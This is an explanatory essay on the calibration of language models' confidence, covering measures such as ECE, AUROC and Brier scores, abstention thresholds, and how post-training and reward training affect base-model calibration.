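# Whether accurate language models know when they are likely to be wrong

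## What does it mean for a model to know when it is likely to be wrong?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict which words come next. Most people use language models through assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which do well on exams written for human professionals. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 medical exam questions to six models from 2024 and 2025, which answered between 85% and 91% correctly. Each model therefore gave between 180 and 310 wrong answers, which a reader can identify only by already knowing the medicine or by getting some sign from the model. Boie and colleagues separate "being right" from "knowing you are right". Researchers study the second by measuring how closely a model's confidence matches its chance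 of being correct, and whether the model declines to answer when that chance is low.

### What an exam score implies

People usually take a doctor's exam result as evidence of more than the ability to answer exam questions. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) points out that candidates sit medical board exams at the end of medical school, so a pass normally follows years of training. The inference also has a psychological basis, because a student needs much the same knowledge to answer a grammar question as to check the answer. Students who do badly on an exam are worse at telling which of their answers were wrong. So a person's high score is some evidence that they have a sense of their limits.

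It is much less clear that the inference works for a language model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that test designers fit the questions and scoring of a human test to a particular population, and that outside this population a score may not measure what they intended. For example, nobody would give the SAT, an American test for college applicants, to small children. Before using a human test on models, they say, one has to establish "measurement invariance", meaning that a person and a model with the same amount of the underlying trait should have the same chance of getting any given score. Their examples are mostly personality and intelligence, but the worry seems to me uncontroversial for self-knowledge, because an ordinary exam does not measure self-knowledge in the first place.

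 A candidate's score goes along with a sense of limits in people, and only testing can show whether it does so in models.

An older result on image recognition gives some reason to doubt that accurate models know when they are likely to be wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on sorting pictures into 100 categories. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The paper suggests a mechanism, without claiming that it is the cause. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still improve its training score by raising its confidence, and it continues to do so even when the extra confidence is unwarranted. The result shows that a more accurate model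 can be more overconfident, but language models differ from image classifiers in many ways, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true of them.

Developers first train a language model only to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using worked examples, human preferences between answers, or rewards for correct answers. Post-training can change the model's confidence, so a finding about a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it.

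Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a functional definition of "know", by which a model monitors its own correctness to the extent that some internal signal separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This definition does not require a separate faculty of introspection, which is also why researchers who study metacognition in animals use similar measures.

### Reading a model's confidence

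A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. An observer with access to these numbers can read off the token probability of an answer without asking the model anything. This works most cleanly on multiple-choice questions. If the model puts 0.7 on the letter B and spreads 0.3 over the other letters, its confidence in B is 70%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), stresses that the prompt must list the options before the model answers. Otherwise the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

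Open questions have no letters to compare, and a long answer gets a low total probability merely by being long. Cacioli therefore averages the logarithm of the probability over the L tokens of the answer:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

He concedes that this measures fluency, which is not the same as truth. Models that write out their reasoning cause a further problem. Once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, even if C is doubtful. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They also could not get token probabilities from OpenAI's o3, or usable ones from DeepSeek.

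Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. Boie and colleagues had each model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every answer option and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1. Stated confidence requires no access to a model's internals and anyone can read it, but it is coarse. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that models typically state a number between 80 and 100, often in steps of 5. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence reports from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from models trained in step-by-step reasoning. Boie and colleagues add that models from different companies may use the scale differently, which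 could account for part of a gap between two models.

A third approach is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. The answers can differ because a model usually picks its next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If it names the same city in nine samples out of ten, an observer can take 90% as its confidence in that city. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* argues that incompatible answers to one factual question indicate that the model has no stable belief behind any of them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a minimal version on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they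 were not. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but also lost some right ones. Checking for agreement does not catch a common misconception that a model has absorbed, because the model will repeat it every time.

A model's token probability and its stated confidence can differ. Michael and colleagues compared the two in three models and found them about equally well calibrated, though stated confidence was often slightly better and token probability tended to be higher. This comparison deserves only modest weight because of the problem with written-out reasoning.

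### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches frequency. Of 100 answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the ideal as

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite test can check this for every possible value of p, so researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

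$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, n_m the number in group m, and acc_m and conf_m are that group's accuracy and average confidence. Some researchers square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives the RMS calibration error and weights large gaps more heavily. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped, so values from different papers are not strictly comparable. Guo and colleagues divided the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions into ten groups, and Michael and colleagues added an eleventh group for answers with a stated confidence of exactly 100%.

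ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers subtract accuracy from average confidence and call a positive result overconfidence. Across the tests by Michael and colleagues, eleven models from 2024 and 2025 stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points. Such an average can hide errors that cancel out. In one test, the models had to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was close. On average, they stated a 34% chance of being within one year of the truth, when the real chance was about 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when the real chance was 92%.

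### Two calibrated models

A model's confidence can be calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. In a city where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right and states 80% confidence on every answer. Model B gets only 60 right. It states 90% confidence on 60 answers, of which 54 (90%) are right, and 15% on the other 40, of which 6 (15%) are right. Both models have zero calibration error because their stated confidence matches their accuracy at every confidence level, but only B's confidence can be used to identify which answers need checking.

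A lacks discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence, whatever the general level of that confidence. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

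All of A's answers have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. B has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 34 = 1,836 of them. Another 54 × 6 + 6 × 34 = 528 pairs are ties, which count as half each and add 264. B's AUROC is therefore 2,100 / 2,400 = 0.875.

Cacioli describes two hypothetical models in which the one with the more useful confidence has the worse expected calibration error (ECE), so anyone choosing by ECE would pick the wrong model. Choosing by AUROC avoids that mistake, but AUROC, unlike some newer measures, doesn't adjust for how many answers were right overall.

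The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared distance between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. Model A scores 0.16 and Model B scores 0.105, so B does better. But accuracy also improves the score. A model that gets 95 out of 100 questions right and states 95% confidence every time scores 0.0475, much better than B, even though it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

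### When a model should decline

A model abstains when it declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a system that can abstain as a pair of functions, one that produces answers and one that selects which answers to give. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, whereas plain accuracy counts a declined question as not correct.

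Lowering coverage can raise selective accuracy if a model's confidence tends to be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) frames the trade-off as either maximizing coverage at a tolerable error rate or minimizing errors at a fixed coverage. Someone who tolerates 10% errors can use Model B on 60 of the 100 questions but can't use Model A at all, because A's confidence doesn't help identify which answers to drop. Model A is the better choice for someone who needs an answer to every question.

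Whether an answer is worth giving depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is more than zero when p(1−t) is greater than (1−p)t. The product pt appears with a minus sign on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. The best policy is to answer only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

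Some exams for people, including national entrance exams in India and earlier versions of the SAT, have used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. They mostly use an equivalent version in which a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns t points. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3, and at 0.9 it is 9. (An earlier preprint of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

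At t = 0.75, Model A answers all 100 questions because its 80% confidence is always above the threshold, and it scores 80 − 20 × 3 = 20. Model B answers the 60 questions on which its stated confidence is 90%, declines the other 40, and scores 54 − 6 × 3 = 36.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers if it answers everything | 80 | 60 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.105 |
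| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Coverage at t = 0.75 | 100% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy at t = 0.75 | 80% | 90% |
| Score at t = 0.75 | 20 | 36 |

The less accurate model, B, scores higher than A only for some values of t. At t = 0.5, A scores 60 and B scores 48. B overtakes A once t passes 0.65 and leads until t reaches 0.9, where even B's most confident answers are no longer worth the risk. How much a model gains from knowing when it is likely to be wrong, compared with knowing more, depends on how bad a wrong answer is.

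### Where self-knowledge can fail

B's result depends on calibration as well as discrimination. A hypothetical Model C gives the same answers as B but states 99% where B states 90%, and 80% where B states 15%. It ranks its answers just as B does, so its AUROC is still 0.875. But its calibration error is 0.314, and at t = 0.75 it answers every question and scores −60. Developers could fix C fairly easily with histogram binning, a method Guo and colleagues describe, which replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level on a separate set of questions. This would turn C's 99% into 90% and its 80% into 15%. Relabeling of this kind can't help Model A separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because A has only one confidence level.

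A Model D might have the same answers and confidence as B but answer every question. It would also score −60, but its confidence would not be at fault. On an ordinary exam, where a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, D would get 60 points and B would get 54, so ordinary scoring rewards guessing.

Testing whether a real model knows when it is likely to be wrong involves three separate questions. Is its confidence calibrated, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right four times in five? Does its confidence distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones? Does it act on its confidence by declining to answer when the chance of being right is too low for the stakes?

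## Do models know what they know before they are trained to be assistants?

A base model is the natural place to start because it hasn't yet been trained to be helpful or to sound sure of itself. It only continues text, so researchers get an answer by writing a question followed by the word "Answer:" and letting the model continue. They often put a few solved examples before the question, which is called few-shot prompting. Leaving the examples out is called zero-shot prompting.

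In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. All four are weak by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use the study's methods and argue about its findings.

### Lettered questions

The study began with multiple-choice questions with lettered options. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups, the probabilities the largest model gave its answers were close to how often those answers were correct. This also held for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and even for a logic test that was hard for the models. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and it also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples. It got worse when a model had to write out its chosen option in full instead of giving the letter.

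Larger models were also more accurate, so accuracy and calibration improved together with model size. But across BIG-bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error. If a model scores 90% on law and 50% on chemistry, that is no reason to think its confidence is better calibrated in law.

The good calibration also depended on having concrete options to compare. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", so a model had to decide whether any of the answers was right instead of just comparing four candidates. Accuracy fell sharply. The probability on the new option did not match how often it was correct, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not help. The change makes some questions ambiguous, but the researchers thought it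 sensible for the vast majority.

A true-or-false version went better. The researchers showed the models one option at a time, either the correct one or a random wrong one, and asked whether it was true. The largest model was well calibrated here except near the ends of the probability scale, where it was overconfident. Its trouble with "none of the above" may therefore have come as much from that phrase as from a lack of knowledge.

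### Judging its own answers

Most questions come without options. Kadavath and colleagues therefore had each model write an answer, and then put that answer into a new prompt of this form:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Proposed answer: Mercury
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)", its estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. The researchers measured P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming problems and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies a missing word in a passage.

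A model has more trouble judging its own answers than someone else's, because it has already rated its own as plausible enough to write. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

Without examples from the same test, P(True) was poorly calibrated. It was usually close to 50%, and in arithmetic it was above 50% for almost every answer, right or wrong. But the largest model gave clearly higher values to its right answers. Adding twenty examples improved the calibration much more than the AUROC. So the model could already rank its answers by how likely they were to be right, and the examples mostly helped it attach the right numbers to that ranking. This resembles the hypothetical Model C, whose confidence was useful once someone had relabeled it.

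P(True) improved further when the prompt first listed five answers that the model had sampled for the same question. In one example, the model had to judge whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States, after seeing a list that contained Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. The list helped a good deal with short answers but less with programs and worked mathematics. Agreement among samples is a weaker sign of correctness in programming, where many different programs can be correct. Larger models wrote more varied correct programs, and the spread of their answers was a worse guide to whether they could solve the problem.

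P(True) was good enough to be of practical use. When Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers with a P(True) above 50%, accuracy among those answers was well above the model's overall accuracy, and the gap widened with model size. They take this as a sign that, as models grow, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them. The researchers applied the cutoff themselves, and the models did not decline to answer anything.

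### Predicting success before answering

A model can estimate P(True) only once it has an answer to evaluate. To decline a question, it has to estimate its chance of answering correctly before it has an answer. Kadavath and colleagues called this second estimate P(IK), for "I know".

To get P(IK), the researchers added an extra output to each base model and trained the model to predict its own success. The model answered each trivia question in the training set 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", which pushed the prediction toward two thirds. On new questions from TriviaQA, the dataset used for training, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated.

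They then applied it to other kinds of questions. The table shows results for the 52-billion-parameter model, trained either on trivia alone or on the first four kinds together. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was in neither training set.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four kinds | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
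| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over to arithmetic, but calibration did not. A model trained only on trivia was better at telling which sums it could do than which trivia questions it could answer, but its Brier score was worse on the sums, and its confidence on new kinds of question was mostly too low. Neither discrimination nor calibration carried over to LAMBADA, where P(IK) was low for nearly every passage. The Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 a model would get by assigning 50% to every passage.

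P(IK) responded sensibly to new information, although the training had used only questions without added context. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Hints for the mathematics problems also raised P(IK). Correct hints raised it more than misleading ones, but misleading hints still raised it somewhat.

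### Own knowledge or general difficulty

A model could do well on all of these tests without any knowledge of itself. Some questions are hard for every model, so a model could separate many of its right answers from its wrong ones just by estimating how hard each question is in general.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects the model's own knowledge or only the question's general difficulty. They used two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different training text, and both learned to predict P(IK) on trivia. General difficulty is the same for both models, so the useful comparison is on questions that only one of them got right. There were 650 such questions for the first model and 826 for the second. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it could answer than on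 those that only the other could. The averages were 0.463 and 0.408 for the first model, and 0.477 and 0.409 for the second.

The differences are in the expected direction but small, about 6 percentage points. On questions they got right, both models also estimated, on average, a less than 50% chance that they were correct. In a follow-up experiment, a predictor of the second model's success worked better when built from the second model than from the first (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the starting model made no difference when predicting the first model's success.

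Later work has mostly confirmed that general difficulty explains much of the result. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that two models with about 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, were no better at predicting their own correctness on MMLU than each other's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge because models tend to get the same questions right. The pairs of assistants they tested matched in correctness on about 80% of factual questions. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a model's correctness from its own internal activity or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. On questions where only one of the two models was right, it gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

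Another way to hold difficulty constant is to compare a model with an earlier version of the same model. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, used versions of open base models saved at different points in training and picked out the questions that one version got right and another got wrong. An estimate based on the question alone gives both versions the same confidence, so it must be wrong about one of them. For one of the models, Marin 8B, they measured confidence as the total probability of the top answer across all its wordings. On Jeopardy questions, this measure had an AUROC of 0.886 overall but only 0.760 on the questions where the model's knowledge had changed. A predictor trained on the same model versions it was tested on reached 0.890 overall and 0.825 on the changed questions, so the model contained information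 about its own knowledge that the simpler measure did not capture.

Even the 0.760 may overstate the model's self-knowledge. Later versions answer more questions correctly, so a rule that always picks the later version does well without considering the question. On TriviaQA, that rule scored 0.783 for the same model.

These results are consistent with models having some access to whether they know a particular fact, but basing their confidence mostly on how hard the question is. A good estimate of difficulty is enough for many purposes because it still identifies risky answers, but it can mislead when a model's knowledge is unusual, for instance when it has learned an obscure subject well or missed a common one.

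### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Nobody trained these base models to be calibrated. The usual explanation for their calibration is that training minimizes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

Suppose that in a certain kind of passage a particular word comes next with frequency q, and the model gives it probability p. The average loss from predicting whether this word comes next is

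$$L(p)=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dp}=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is zero only at p = q, so the model gets the lowest loss by giving the true frequency. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is also one, but plain accuracy isn't, because a right answer counts the same at 51% confidence as at 99%.

If a model says 70% where the true frequency is 60%, its average loss is 0.696. Saying 60% would reduce it to 0.673. This doesn't prove that real models are calibrated, because no real model reaches the lowest possible loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker assumption, that training leaves no "easy wins". Changing every 70% to 60% is a simple correction, so if it would lower the loss, a model trained on enormous amounts of text should already have learned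 it.

There is some direct evidence that models' next-word probabilities are well calibrated. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that recalibrating these probabilities lowers the loss of Pythia, Qwen2.5 and other public models by less than 0.05%. A better correction might lower the loss more, so this figure is only a lower bound on the miscalibration.

The argument also explains why language models differ from the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found to be overconfident. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate, and often continue training after the loss on new pictures has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it starts to rise.

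Even for single words, the argument does not imply good discrimination, because a model can remove a constant bias from its confidence without learning which of its answers are wrong. The loss also compares the model's predictions with what people write, which is not always true. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The large models in the 2022 study were well calibrated on it, but only when they were shown the answer options.

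A model can also be calibrated on individual words but not on longer text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares base models' uncertainty as they generate text with their loss on text written by people. The two would match in a calibrated model, but in the models tested the uncertainty was much higher. The gap grew as the text got longer, which suggests that errors accumulate. Larger models did only slightly better. At the estimated rate, shrinking the gap by a factor of 10 would take 10 billion times as much training data.

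### From words to meanings

Different wordings of one answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", divide its probability between them. Nakkiran and colleagues define confidence over meanings by adding up the probabilities of all the strings z that express the same answer k to a question x:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

Here B maps each string to its meaning. The model's answer is the meaning with the largest total, and that total is its confidence. In practice, the researchers sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

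They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no relabeling of its confidence would lower its loss. But the relabeling has to work through individual words. To lower the total probability of "Paris" answers from 70% to 60%, a model must adjust the probability of its first word, which requires some idea of what its answer will be. So the theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can anticipate its own answer before it starts writing, even if it doesn't know the correct answer.

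The theory is only partly proved. It assumes that there are no easy wins. For the last step, the researchers show that a model able to anticipate its answers could represent the correction in a simple way, but they don't show that training would find it.

More than 650 experiments tested the theory on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia and factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were almost always well calibrated. This held for mathematics as well as trivia, and for models with under a billion parameters.

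Accuracy was not correlated with calibration error among these models. A small model that got most questions wrong was about as well calibrated as a large one that got many right, because its confidence was correspondingly low. The 2022 study had found that calibration improved with size, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that other work on multiple-choice questions found the same. The results may differ because small models have trouble with the lettered format itself, which is less of a problem when they can answer freely.

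Base models were less well calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the most common of a model's 50 answers was nearly always right, but the answers were often far from unanimous, so the confidence was too low. The theory predicts poor calibration here because a model can't predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done yet, which is also why reasoning in steps improves the answer.

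To check this explanation, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 models to predict each model's own spread of final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this spread well, the model was also well calibrated. The add-on did badly mostly when the model wrote out its reasoning.

This is the clearest evidence on whether more accurate base models are also better calibrated. Calibration seems to come from the training objective, and a base model can be well calibrated at almost any level of accuracy. When reasoning made the models much more accurate on GSM8K, their calibration got worse, though they erred toward underconfidence.

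### Tests on newer base models

Work published in 2026 found more mixed results, partly because it measured confidence differently. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had base models score answers written by the assistants built from them, using the average probability the base model gave to the words in each answer. The calibration error (ECE) was between 0.03 and 0.11 on TriviaQA, and between 0.23 and 0.32 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. These results don't directly contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, since the base models had not written the answers and an average over words partly measures fluency. But they show that confidence measured this way can be well calibrated on one set of questions and badly calibrated on another.

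*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports errors of 0.17 to 0.40 for three base models that had to read a message and identify what the user wanted. The confidence measure was only approximate, and sorting messages into categories is less like ordinary text than answering trivia is.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) labels its starting model "Base" in its tables, but the model is Qwen3-8B, which had already gone through post-training. The model's calibration error was 0.075 on MATH-500, where it was right 85% of the time, but 0.46 and 0.49 on two years of AIME, a harder mathematics competition, where it was right 28% and 20% of the time. These results would otherwise seem a stronger counterexample, but because of the post-training they belong with the evidence on assistants.

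*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) is the most direct successor to the 2022 study. It tested six open base models on MMLU and measured confidence in several ways, including the probability of each answer letter, P(True) for each option, and a percentage the model wrote for each option.

| Base model | Accuracy | ECE, letters | ECE, P(True) | Brier, P(True) | ECE, written percentage |
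| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.193 | 0.348 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.173 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0.456 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.180 | 0.521 |

The letter probabilities are fairly well calibrated in all six models. The larger model is slightly better calibrated in two of the families, but the larger Gemma is less well calibrated than the smaller one, even though it is right far more often.

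Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate of the six models, has nearly perfect calibration, the best in the P(True) column, but its P(True) barely distinguishes right options from wrong ones. One option in four is correct, so a model that gave every option a 25% chance would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma 3 4B scores 0.188. Llama 3.1 70B has a similar calibration error but a Brier score of 0.099, so its P(True) is much better at distinguishing right options from wrong ones.

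The written percentages are much worse than the letter probabilities in every model. Wang and colleagues likewise left out written confidence for base models because it did badly in early experiments. A base model can thus have well-calibrated probabilities over the answers and still write a poor number when asked how sure it is. A reader without access to the probabilities would see only that number.

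## What does training on human preferences and rewards do to confidence?

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, OpenAI compared the probability that GPT-4 gave to each answer letter with how often that letter was correct. The base model's calibration error was 0.007, which is nearly perfect, but after post-training it was 0.074, about ten times as large. Both figures average over all four letters of each question, including letters that got almost no probability, so they probably understate the error for the letter the model chose. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, so it did not make the model worse in general.

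Newer open models show the same pattern as GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested the assistants built from their six base models, again using the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters on MMLU.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
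| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every assistant was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. The increase in calibration error ranged from 5 percentage points in the larger Llama to 36 in the smaller Gemma. The researchers also ran the assistants on plain text, without the formatting that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. Post-training alone added 13 points to the average calibration error, and the chat format added about 3 more.

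### Temperature scaling

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested an assistant that they had made from their base models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose between pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant's token probabilities looked very poorly calibrated on three tests, but one adjustment, with the same setting for every test, largely corrected the calibration on all three.

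The adjustment was temperature scaling. A language model first gives each option i a score z_i and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and a higher T flattens them. Kadavath and colleagues used T = 2.5. If a model puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of three others, this setting lowers the 97% to 67.5%. If it puts 70% on one option and 10% on each of the others, the 70% falls to 42%.

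Temperature scaling corrects only the general level of confidence. It divides every score by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged, so the model picks the same answers and its accuracy stays the same. If there are only two options, the order of confidence across questions doesn't change either, so neither does the AUROC. With four options, a few answers can change places in that order, because the scaled confidence also depends on how the model spread the remaining probability, but the adjustment adds no information about which answers are right.

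The success of a single temperature suggests that RLHF had stretched the gaps between the scores by a similar factor everywhere. Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised by this, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. But they warned that heavier training might distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

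Later results are less encouraging. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, applied temperature scaling to four open assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On questions like those used for fitting, it reduced the calibration error by 42% to 60%, leaving errors of 0.06 to 0.11. On a separate science test, it reduced the error by 74% for one model but only 12% for another, so a temperature fitted to one set of questions may not work well on a different set.

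### Why rewards make a model more confident

Suppose that one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model trained to predict text gets the lowest log loss by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Now suppose that training gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model gives the first answer with probability s, its expected reward is

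$$0.6s+0.4(1-s)=0.4+0.2s,$$

which is highest at s = 1. The best policy is to give the first answer every time. Its token probability is then 100%, although its chance of being right is still 60%. The probability has become a description of what the model will do and no longer estimates whether the answer is correct. Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't help either, because it will give the same answer each time.

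Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for training with automatically checked answers, now a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming. Unless the training also encourages variety, the model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. They argue that the model will then be just as confident on similar questions where that response is wrong, because small changes to a question change the model's scores only slightly.

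In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the calibration error of the token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248.

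The calibration error fell because the model became more accurate, not because its confidence became more sensible. An overconfident model that gains 11 points of accuracy without changing its confidence should lose about 11 points of calibration error. This one lost only 6, so its confidence must have risen too. Its confidence also became a slightly worse guide to which answers were right, as the AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749.

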